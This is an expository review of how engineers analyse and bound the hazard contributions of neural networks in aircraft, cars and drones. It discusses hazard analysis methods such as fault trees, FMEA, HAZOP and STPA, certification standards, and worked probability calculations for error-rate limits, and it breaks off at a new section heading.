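# Reviewing the learned behaviour of an adaptive system for contributions to system hazards

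## What learned behaviour is and how it can contribute to a hazard

A learned function is software whose mapping from inputs to outputs comes from training rather than from code a programmer wrote line by line. Carmakers use learned functions to find lanes and pedestrians in camera images, and engineers have built others for aircraft collision avoidance, flight control and medical imaging. Before people depend on a machine that contains a learned function, a safety review has to establish how the function could help put the whole machine in a dangerous state, and whether its behaviour stays within acceptable limits. Reviewers have done this for programmed software for decades, but learned functions are harder to review because often nobody has written down their behaviour, either as a complete set of requirements or as readable code.

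### Training and neural networks

Most of the learned functions that concern safety reviewers are neural networks. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, describe the basic element, the neuron, as a weighted sum of inputs that passes through an activation function. In symbols, with inputs x, weights w and a constant b:

$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

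Older networks typically used an S-shaped curve for φ. Many current ones use the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so each unit is in effect off or on. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and b = −1, inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the unit outputs 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0. A network arranges these units in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer produces the network's answer, such as a steering angle or a score for "pedestrian".

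Training sets the network's weights, which determine how it behaves. In supervised learning, engineers collect examples that pair an input with the desired output, and choose a loss function that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The back-propagation algorithm works backwards from the error at the output and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This repeats until the loss is acceptably small. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead of labelled examples. An algorithm adjusts the network so that its actions produce more of a reward that engineers have defined.

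Training does not guarantee a correct function. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) points out that training adjusts millions or billions of numbers and rarely brings the loss to zero. Even zero loss on the training examples would not guarantee correct results on images that the network receives after release. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) notes that retraining can produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

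Wilkinson and colleagues describe a small example, an aircraft fuel gauge that the companies Goodrich and Barron Associates developed. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond unevenly, so no simple formula converts sensor signals into a fuel level. Engineers usually use a very large lookup table instead, which they fill in from a detailed simulation of the fuel system. The two companies used the same simulation to generate training examples for a network, which then estimated the fuel level with far less computing. Once the error was low enough across the inputs, they stopped training and fixed the weights.

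### Frozen models and systems that keep learning

Wilkinson and colleagues, who worked at NASA and Honeywell, wrote their report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which published it without adopting it as policy. They define an adaptive system as one that uses active feedback to change its behaviour in pursuit of a goal, as the system or its surroundings change. A flight controller that picks its settings from a table according to airspeed is not adaptive by this definition, because engineers worked out every entry in advance and feedback does not change them.

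The feedback may run only during development, as with the fuel gauge. The product is then a frozen model, a learned function whose parameters no longer change after release. The feedback may also continue in service, either continuously or from time to time. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. Engineers can put each version of a frozen model through a full safety process before anyone flies with it. They cannot qualify every version of a system that learns in operation, so they have to secure the learning process itself.

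### Hazards, losses and hazard contributions

Safety engineers use "hazard" in a narrower sense than in everyday speech. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) defines a loss as an undesired event such as death, injury or property damage, and a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings.

Suppose the fuel-gauge network reads correctly at every point where its developers tested it, but reads far too high for some combination of sensor signals in between. The crew trust the gauge and decide not to stop for fuel. The aircraft is now in the air with too little fuel to reach a runway, and that state is the hazard. If weather closes the nearest airport, the loss follows. The high reading is the learned function's hazard contribution, meaning the way its output helped bring about the hazard.

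The wrong reading would have been only a nuisance if the crew had compared the gauge with the fuel loaded minus the fuel burnt, or if a separate low-level switch had set off a warning. This is why engineers judge safety for the whole system. The National Academies committee defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. Testing a network on a bench can measure its error rate, but the severity of the harm depends on the aircraft, the crew and the weather.

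*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) distinguishes hazard contributions from errors. It describes a hypothetical lane-keeping function whose training data contained no roads with temporary or removed markings. On such a road, the network may correctly locate an old line and accurately estimate the distance to it, and the accurate output may then help steer the car into the neighbouring lane. Many wrong outputs, meanwhile, endanger no one. The paper therefore separates the reference value that defines accuracy from a safety threshold that engineers derive from the state of the whole vehicle. A high accuracy score shows only that outputs are close to the reference value, not that they meet the safety threshold.

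ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues object that this leaves out cases where nothing malfunctions but the car is still in danger, such as when drivers stop watching the road because they think the automation is smarter than it is. A companion standard, ISO 21448, now covers systems that work as designed but meet situations they can't handle.

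### What conventional assurance takes for granted

Safety assurance for programmed software is based on the idea that correct behaviour "can be specified, predicted, and verified" before operation, as Wilkinson and colleagues put it. Engineers state what the system must do, then refine this into requirements for each component, a design and finally code, checking each step against the one before. DO-178C, the principal standard for aircraft software, distinguishes high-level requirements from low-level ones, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. It also sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines which of the standard's objectives a trained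 network could meet. Three familiar practices are difficult to apply to such a network.

An engineer can review a programmed rule by reading it and comparing it with the requirement behind it, because a person wrote the rule for other people to understand. Learned behaviour can't be reviewed this way when it is stored as a list of weights, because the list contains no readable rule to compare with the requirement.

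Another is requirements tracing, in which engineers link every requirement to the code that fulfils it and every piece of code back to a requirement. The safety argument depends on these links because a reviewer can follow them from a hazard to the requirement that guards against it, and then to the code that fulfils that requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map individual weights to specific functions in this way. The FAA similarly states that for a learned implementation the links from one level of requirements to the next "are broken".

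The remaining practice is structural coverage, where the failure is easier to miss because the numbers look excellent. Engineers write tests from the requirements and record which parts of the code those tests run. If a program has a branch that silences an alarm below 500 feet and no test enters it, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains a function that nobody asked for. The measurement is useful because it reveals a gap that engineers must explain. The code of a neural network, by contrast, is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, and almost any input runs all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result in which a single randomly chosen test input achieved 100% code coverage. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which works through the DO-178C objectives for a network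 that recognises airport signs, also leaves out code coverage as unrepresentative.

Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a frozen network can satisfy every objective at level D, the second lowest. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at level D. The reasoning holds, but it gives limited reassurance. The network passes because the standard does not require such close scrutiny of software whose failure would have only minor effects, and the problem remains in full at level C and above.

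### Why training breaks the assumption

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) attributes these difficulties to the lack of a specification and the unreadable logic of the trained model.

Their example of a missing specification is the pedestrian. No one can write down rules that pick out every pedestrian and nothing else, since people know the category partly through examples. This is also why developers turn to training. But a training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only the cases that somebody collected, while a specification covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many. The training set may leave out dangerous situations because they are rare, and road conditions may change over the years until it no longer represents them. Salay and colleagues suggested in their earlier paper that a partial specification,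 such as "a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall", could filter out some false detections. Such a rule would not help a system detect a child half hidden behind a parked van.

A separate problem is that some learned logic is unreadable. Reviewers can inspect some trained models, such as a weather model built from named quantities like temperature and type of precipitation, but a neural network's internal values have no such names. Salay and Czarnecki observe that readable logic would help even without a specification, because any reviewer knows enough about pedestrians to spot a bad rule for recognising them.

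For each obstacle, they also estimated what share of the verification and testing methods in the software part of ISO 26262 remains usable. They gave a "highly recommended" method twice the weight of a "recommended" one and averaged the share over the standard's four risk levels.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable logic | 50% | 52% |
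| Specification available, but unreadable logic | 26% | 97% |

Unreadable logic mainly hinders verification, the checking of each design step against the previous one, and has little effect on testing. A missing specification rules out half the methods for both, because a tester who does not know the right answer cannot score the test. Salay and Czarnecki did not score the two obstacles in combination, but a pedestrian detector has both. The share of methods that still apply to it can be no higher than the lower figure in each column, which is about a quarter for verification and half for testing. These percentages weight methods by how strongly the standard recommends them, and do not measure how many faults each method would find.

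These obstacles do not always occur together. Smith and colleagues remark that if engineers could write a full specification, they might not need machine learning. The fuel gauge is an exception. Its developers had a detailed simulation that gave the right answer for any sensor reading, and they wanted a network because it was compact. The network's weights were as unreadable as any other network's, but the developers devised a mathematical analysis showing that its output stayed well behaved between the test points. No comparable source of right answers exists for camera images of a street, and there are too many possible images to check one by one.

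### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

Engineers had recognised much of this long before learned functions reached the road in large numbers. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote that analytical methods for certifying neural networks were completely absent, and that industry therefore confined them mostly to advisory roles. Developers of the time supported their networks with good scores on test data. Kurd and Kelly wanted a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and they proposed four criteria that such an argument should meet:

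1. The network maps inputs to outputs correctly. It may cover only part of the desired function, provided engineers can identify and control the hazards of that part.
2. Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable. In particular, further learning must not spoil responses that were right before.
3. It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set, either by detecting and suppressing them or by keeping the output safe. Kurd and Kelly made this criterion optional, depending on the application.
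4. It produces no hazardous outputs, whatever the quality of the input. Monitors or fixed bounds on the output are among the means they suggest.

This is still a good list of what to demonstrate, but it gives less guidance on how, and Kurd and Kelly left the detailed supporting arguments to later work. They held that probing a network from outside could not establish that its mapping was correct, and that engineers would need some view of what happens inside.

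The criterion on correct mapping also has the pedestrian problem, since a mapping can only be judged correct against a target function that someone can state. The criterion on hazardous outputs has a subtler weakness, which is that it depends on the quality of the hazard analysis. Kurd and Kelly define a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or target function. The lane-keeping network that accurately measures its distance from a removed line could satisfy the criterion and still put the car in the wrong lane, unless somebody had thought of removed lines when specifying the set.

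Kurd and Kelly expected safety to reduce performance, and gave the example of a network that may learn during development but not in use. Aviation standards bodies have started with the same restriction. The August 2025 draft of *ARP6983 / ED-324*, a planned SAE International and EUROCAE standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, covers only models trained by supervised learning and then frozen, and nothing above level C. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, also covers reinforcement learning in the latest version of its concept paper, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. When the article appeared, the agency had not yet answered the public comments on its first proposed AI rules.

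## Hazard analysis: tracing a system hazard to the learned function

Kurd and Kelly's rule that a network must produce no hazardous outputs helps only after somebody has worked out which outputs are hazardous. Safety engineers call this work hazard analysis. They start from a dangerous state of the whole system and ask what could cause it. They also start from a single component and ask what happens to the system if its output is wrong, late or missing. In programmed software, both methods usually lead to a requirement or a piece of code, but in a learned function they lead to a behaviour that nobody wrote down. Most of the newer methods try to address this problem.

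### Working down from the hazard

Fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, is a common way to trace a hazard down to its causes. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes the steps. The analyst puts the hazard at the top, asks which events could cause it, joins them with "and" or "or", and repeats the question for each event until only basic events remain. The finished tree gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the hazard.

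In the fuel-gauge example, the hazard is "airborne with too little fuel to reach a runway". One cut set has three members: the gauge reads too high, the crew do not compare the reading with the fuel loaded and burnt, and the low-level switch does not trigger. The fault tree is less useful for analysing the first of these. For an ordinary sensor, "reads too high" is a basic event, and engineers can look up how often it happens, but for most networks nobody can tell from the parts which inputs will make the reading too high.

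*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies the US Navy's version of downward analysis to an invented programme in which two robots walk to the same person and each hands over a hazardous package. A neural network on each robot recognises the recipient from camera and infrared images. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

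Under the military standard MIL-STD-882E, analysts rate a function by the severity of the worst mishap it could cause and by how much control the software has, from autonomous to influential. The two ratings together set a criticality index, which determines how much checking the function needs. Nagy and Sivapragasam found no need to change this step. A package delivered to the wrong person does the same harm whether a network or a programmed rule chose the recipient, so analysts can rate the function before anyone has decided how to build it.

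A function that can cause a catastrophe and has no independent safeguard gets the top index, which requires code-level coverage tests that reveal very little about a network. Adding an independent safeguard lowers the index by one step, and those tests are then no longer compulsory. The paper therefore recommends that developers first justify using a trained function at all, and then justify leaving it unsupervised. This is sensible advice, although somebody still has to show that the human or the backup would notice a wrong recipient in time.

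One level further down, in the subsystem that contains the learned function, Nagy and Sivapragasam needed new questions, mostly about data. Could a corrupted message produce inputs unlike any in the training set? Could the developers find or simulate enough examples of such corruption? Do the training data come from the same kind of source as the data the function will receive in service?

### Working up from the output: hazard contribution modes

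In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the components, write down how each can fail, and trace each failure up to its effect on the system. Because FMEA starts from failures, it misses outputs that are correct but still dangerous, so Smith and colleagues propose sorting a learned function's outputs by hazard contribution mode instead.

They cross two distinctions. Performance is expected if the function behaves as it did when its developers validated it, on inputs that the requirements cover. It is unexpected if the behaviour emerges only in operation. Separately, an output is accurate if it lies close to the reference value, which may be a true measurement or, in reinforcement learning, the action that earns the most reward. Otherwise it is in error. Each of the four modes has an invented example:

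| | Accurate output | Output in error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected performance** | A lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to a lane marking that road workers have removed, and the car enters the neighbouring lane | Sensor and processing errors make the lane edge seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane |
| **Unexpected performance** | An unmanned aircraft banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, where the rules of the air require a right turn | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car does not brake |

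When two aircraft meet head-on, the rules require both to turn right, which moves them apart because they are facing each other. A function trained by reinforcement learning may have learned that banking left also avoids collisions in many encounters, and received full reward for doing so. But if the other aircraft has a human pilot who obeys the rules, a left turn takes the unmanned aircraft towards the same side as the pilot is turning.

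More accuracy would not help here, because the action is already optimal by the measure the engineers chose. Similarly, a better camera would only locate the removed lane marking more precisely. A reviewer who works only from a list of the network's errors will miss both cases, even if the list is complete.

The requirement sets a third limit on error, which can differ from both the accuracy bound and the safety threshold. Suppose engineers call a distance estimate accurate if its error is within 5 centimetres, and the requirement allows errors of up to 20 centimetres. On a wide road, an error of 15 centimetres is inaccurate but meets the requirement and is harmless. In a lane between concrete barriers with only 4 centimetres to spare, an error of 4.5 centimetres is unsafe, even though the estimate counts as accurate and meets the requirement.

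Smith and colleagues concede that the rows for expected and unexpected behaviour differ little in concept, and they separate them mainly because the remedies differ. Developers can prevent much of the expected behaviour by adding the missing condition to the training data or by penalising the behaviour in the loss function. Unexpected behaviour requires more reliance on detection and backup while the system runs. A case can therefore move from the unexpected row to the expected one during a review. Once an analyst has written down "oncoming aircraft turns right", for example, the developers can train and test for it. Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide to thinking, for use alongside FMEA, and do not claim that they are complete.

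### Guide words

Accurate outputs can be hazardous, so analysts need prompts that help them identify specific cases. The chemical industry has had such prompts since the 1970s. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of specialists goes through a plant design element by element and combines guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "late", with attributes such as flow or pressure. For each combination, the team asks what could cause it, what it would lead to and what would prevent it.

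*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts the list of guide words to learned perception in road vehicles. It keeps nine of the classic guide words, gives them new meanings and adds "intermittent". "More" covers errors such as that of an aircraft ground-guidance system that detected the joins in the concrete as well as the painted centre lines. "Other than" covers errors such as that of a Tesla that classified the moon as an amber traffic light.

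Many such deviations are harmless. Another Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, but Molloy and McDermid judge that this was probably not a hazard because the phantom truck would vanish as the car moved on. The phantom traffic light could be worse if the car slowed down in front of drivers who saw no reason for it to do so. The analyst therefore has to know the road situation and the rest of the vehicle's design before deciding which entries matter.

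The fatal collision between an Uber test car and Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much the effect of a classifier's error can depend on the rest of the design. In the seconds before impact, the car's software repeatedly changed its classification of her, an "intermittent" deviation. This might have done little harm by itself, but the software also discarded an object's movement history each time the label changed, so it could not work out that she was crossing the car's path. An analyst would have needed to examine the classifier and the tracking code together to find this hazard, because the classifier alone would have shown only an unstable label, and the tracking rule works well enough when labels are stable.

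In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues apply guide words further inside the learned function. Their method, HILLS, has one level for the system, one for the machine learning life cycle (collecting data, labelling, setting up training) and one for the inside of the network. They tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock.

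At the system level, "no action" leads to an erratic trajectory. One possible cause is a loss of camera data, and one remedy is an acoustic guidance system. Misclassification can also cause trouble, but the system-level analysis does not explain why it occurs. The life-cycle level includes one reason, the deviation "wrong label", which means that someone labelled training images incorrectly and so lowered the network's accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because a bad label harms nobody until it affects the vehicle's movement. They also add guide words, including "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

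The trace becomes less specific as it moves from the system into the network. At the network level, it attributes "wrong outputs" to "imprecise extracting" of image features, which it blames on too few layers and proposes to fix by adding more. That would apply to many image networks, and it does not help a reviewer identify the kind of water in which this vehicle would miss its dock. The links between levels are also weak. HILLS connects entries that share a guide word, so "no localisation" at a lower level becomes a candidate cause of "no action" at a higher one. Qi and colleagues admit that experts choose guide words subjectively, and that the linking works only in the ideal case where they choose the same ones. They also sketch a network of probabilities to join the levels, but its numbers are illustrative.

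### STPA and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, starts from commands instead of components. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, whether or not any part has broken. Analysts define the losses and the hazards, then draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back. For every command they then ask how it could be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action, here with automatic braking as the example:

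1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The car does not brake for a stationary lorry.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. The car brakes hard on an empty motorway and the driver behind runs into it.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes come on when the car can no longer stop in time.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The car releases the brakes while it is still closing on the lorry.

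After identifying the unsafe control actions, the analysts ask why each could happen. A sensor may have failed, a message may have arrived late, or the controller may have used an incorrect model of the road. STPA therefore suits learned functions, whose output can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. Molloy and McDermid think it suits the analysis of a whole vehicle, but they prefer guide words for perception, where the concern is the information that flows through the system.

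STPA requires analysts to pick out the commands a system issues. But a network trained by reinforcement learning to fly a drone from take-off to landing turns sensor readings into a continuous stream of small adjustments, none of which is labelled "avoid obstacle".

### RL-STPA and the simulated drone

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) divide the mission instead of the controller. They train the network on the whole task, then test it separately on each phase, treating the phase as if it were a command. If they find unsafe actions, they limit the network's use or change its training, then repeat the cycle.

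Their demonstration uses a simulated quadrotor that delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and put the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The hazards are coming closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The team trained the network for 20 million time steps and split the mission into three subtasks: take-off and point-to-point flight, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance.

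For that subtask the four types of unsafe control action become: no avoidance when an obstacle is near, avoidance when there is no obstacle, avoidance too late, and avoidance too weak to keep a safe distance. In each run the drone started on one side of an obstacle and had to reach a point on the other side. The team then raised the wind:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
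| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In still air with a cluster of three trees instead of one, success was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the drone avoiding obstacles too weakly or too strongly, and it did both in the 9 m/s wind. They conclude that the network is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, meaning obstacles of constant size and winds of up to 4.5 m/s.

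The data do not support that conclusion. The paper gives 20 runs for the still-air baseline, for the three-tree test and for the 9 m/s wind, and the remaining percentages also fit 20 runs each. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This chance drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

So a perfect score in still air is compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure at up to one obstacle in seven. At 4.5 m/s, which the paper includes in the safe range, one run in 20 failed, and the same kind of calculation gives a possible failure rate of up to about 22%. These rates are per obstacle, and a flight through a forest meets many obstacles. The runs do show that performance gets much worse somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s, because the fall from 19 successes to 11 is too large to be explained by chance, though the further fall from 11 to 8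 could easily be chance.

A second problem would remain even with thousands of runs. The paper reports that in the baseline, with one tree and no wind, the drone came closer than the minimum separation, though no loss followed. But violating minimum separation is the first hazard on the team's list, so by STPA's worst-case definition the hazard occurred in the condition with a 100% success rate. The success rate measured whether the drone got past the tree, not whether it stayed in a safe state.

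The close passes in still air are the best argument for using STPA. They count as a finding only because the analysts had already defined separation as a safety matter, and a test that scored only whether the drone arrived would have missed them. Testing the drone in wind, by contrast, did not require STPA.

In the last step of the cycle, the team added training stages at each wind level, with 3 million time steps per stage, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. It left the results of this retraining for future work, so the paper does not show whether the changes helped or made the drone worse at something else. The method also calls for tests with sensor noise, delayed responses and fog, but the team reported only tests that varied wind and obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario, and that they can correlate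 conditions with failures but have little insight into why the network fails.

### The dispute over failure-mode analysis

Some safety researchers think FMEA is the wrong tool for learned functions. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that FMEA came from hardware engineering and keeps its assumptions. Electronic parts fail at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and only a design change removes them. Learned functions are even harder to analyse, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. FMEA also examines parts one at a time, so it misses emergent behaviour, which arises only when the parts work together.

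Advocates of STPA make a similar criticism of the older methods in general. Thomas, in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, says that techniques such as fault trees overlook flawed requirements, bad interactions between components and software errors, but grants that they have worked well against component failures. Abdulkhaleq (2015) points out that fault trees, HAZOP and a close relative of FMEA all date from before computers were common in engineered systems. Their age alone is weak evidence against them, but the Tempe collision is a good example of an interaction that a part-by-part list would probably miss.

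FMEA can find hazards that the newer method, STPA, misses. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and compared the results with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22. After matching the duplicates, they had 30 distinct hazards, of which 8 came only from FMEA. Their matching table lists 11 that came only from STPA, though a diagram in the paper gives 9. The counts differ because two broad STPA hazards each match two narrower FMEA ones.

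Software errors were common on both lists, which counts against the view that FMEA only finds broken hardware. The critics have some support on interactions between components, which were involved in 2 of the 11 hazards that only STPA found and none of the 8 that only FMEA found. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages. Neither method found any hazards from human error, which the researchers attribute to the driver's small role in this system.

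Both sides accept some use of FMEA. Khlaaf accepts it for component defects within a wider analysis of the whole system, and Smith and colleagues want hazard contribution modes used alongside it. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the scoring. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, analysts rate each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk number between 1 and 125. An engineer can take the probability for a pump from maintenance records, but a pedestrian detector has no comparable figure because its error rate depends on where and when people drive the car. Multiplying a guess by two other ratings produces a number that still looks like a measurement. Analysts do not need that number to list the ways in which a learned output could be wrong and trace each one up to the level of the vehicle.

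### How much depends on the analysts

Molloy and McDermid call hazard identification a creative process, and none of these methods changes that. The guide word "other than" prompts an analyst to ask what else a camera system might take for a traffic light, but the analyst still has to think of the moon. Similarly, RL-STPA produced a result about wind because its developers had put wind on their list.

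Few studies measure how much the choice of method matters, and the comparisons here were not designed to test learned functions. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran the most controlled comparison. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven, and each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). The groups wrote safety requirements for the software, which the researchers counted and sorted by type.

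| Method | Types of requirement covered | Share of all requirements reported | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 70% | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 60% | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 30% | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best and took longest. The paper calls the middle column "recall", but the three values add up to 100%, so they are shares of what the students wrote down, not of everything there was to find. The counts also don't reflect how important each requirement was. Each method's score is based on only three group sessions, with students who rated their own experience of safety analysis as low.

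Other comparisons also favour STPA. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and colleagues compared it with the standard civil aviation process on an aircraft wheel brake, and found hazards that the standard process had omitted. STPA is Leveson's own method, so that comparison was not independent. For systems with several interacting, software-heavy parts, *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, the downward method that Nagy and Sivapragasam used.

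The results of comparing methods depend partly on the people who used them. Only FMEA found eight of the hazards on the collision avoidance system, which may be because of the method or because someone took a fresh look at the same diagram. Either way, a reviewer has reason to look for more than one analysis, since a developer who had stopped after one would have missed at least a quarter of the 30 known hazards. Automated search in simulation can try far more combinations of conditions than any team, but it too varies only the conditions that somebody chose to include.

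## Setting the limit: what counts as acceptably bounded

A hazard analysis of the fuel gauge might conclude that the gauge must not read too high. Engineers cannot test or prove this until somebody decides how far above the true level is too high, and how often and in what conditions the gauge may read that high. These decisions set a bound, a limit that the engineers must then show the behaviour stays within. A badly chosen bound can spoil all the later work, because a network may pass every test against a limit that has little to do with the hazard.

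### Four kinds of bound

A bound on outputs restricts the values that a learned function can pass to the rest of the machine. For example, one line of ordinary code could stop a flight-control network from moving a control surface by more than five degrees. The limit holds for every input, including those nobody thought of, but it may give little protection because an output within the limit can still be wrong. A fuel gauge whose reading is capped at a full tank can still show full when half the fuel is gone.

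A bound on error rate limits how often the output may be wrong. It allows individual errors, and it is meaningful only for a stated operating domain, the range of conditions in which people may use the system. An aircraft's detector that misses 1% of signs at noon may miss 30% at dusk, so its overall error rate depends on how often the aircraft moves at dusk.

A bound on change limits how far further training can move the behaviour away from what reviewers approved. One example is Kurd and Kelly's rule that new learning must not spoil old correct responses. For a frozen model the bound is zero, which is largely why regulators have started with frozen models and left retrained ones for later.

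A bound on reachable states, such as the delivery drone's minimum separation of 0.25 metres, limits where the whole machine can end up. This is the only kind of bound that excludes a hazard directly, because a hazard is a state of the system. It is also the hardest to establish, because engineers have to analyse the closed loop, meaning the network together with the drone, wind and trees that affect its next input.

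Meeting one of these bounds does not guarantee meeting the others. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with a heading one degree off moves sideways by about half a metre every second. A lane-keeping function could therefore stay within a tight output bound at every moment and still leave the lane if its small errors all pointed the same way for a few seconds. A single large error lasting a tenth of a second might have no effect.

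### From a safety objective to an error rate

In civil aviation, engineers decide how often a failure may happen by rating its severity and looking up the corresponding safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability. A failure that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload counts as minor, and may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average. They then divide this allowance among the parts of the aircraft that could cause the failure.

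Traditionally only hardware gets a share of the allowance. The standards treat software failures as development mistakes and require stricter development where the consequences are worse, which is the purpose of levels A to E. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a learned function can have a failure probability too. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image, so nothing about the network is random. The images it meets do vary, however, and some are more common than others. If *f* is the network, its failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

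$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \,:\, f(x)\ \text{is wrong}} P(x)$$

A network's failure probability depends on its surroundings as well as on the network itself. Suppose a network fails on two kinds of image, which make up 3% and 1% of what the camera sees, so its failure probability is 4%. At an airport where the first kind makes up 20% of the images and the second still 1%, the same network has a failure probability of 21%.

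Pai applies this to an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, which Dmitriev and colleagues had analysed earlier. A neural network searches each image from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs, and ordinary code counts the detections to determine whether to confirm a sign. If a sign is confirmed, the crew get a warning. Pai leaves out automatic braking and assumes that pilots are also looking for the signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure.

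The fault tree allows the sign detector to miss 4 signs in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 and applies it to each taxi operation.

The detector has 12 images in which to find a sign. Detection must begin at 85 metres, and the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second). At that speed, it covers about 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the 12 images.

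The counting code confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, so the system misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss on one image, and the misses are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The factor in large brackets counts the ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are misses. With *p* = 0.1, the probability of exactly seven misses is 0.000047 and of exactly eight is 0.000003, and the remaining terms are negligible. The total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the objective of 2 in 10,000. The miss rate could rise to 12.4% before the total reached the objective, so Pai requires at most 10% to leave a margin.

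This result is attractive because a network that overlooks one image in ten is easy to build, and the counting rule turns it into a system that overlooks one sign in 20,000. Pai also gives developers a reason for the 10% target, whereas much of the earlier work on learned functions stated a target without giving a reason.

Two parts of the derivation need more work. The objective for missed signs is easiest to meet with a low threshold, since a rule that confirmed a sign after a single detection would miss it only if the network failed on all 12 images. Such a rule would also raise many false alarms, which Pai leaves for later, conceding that the requirements are too optimistic without them. Another requirement caps the share of misses in a set of 12 images at 18.7%, which allows two misses but not three. By the same binomial formula, a network with exactly the permitted 10% miss rate would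 have three or more misses in about one set in nine, so the two requirements are inconsistent if the cap applies to every set.

### When the misses come together

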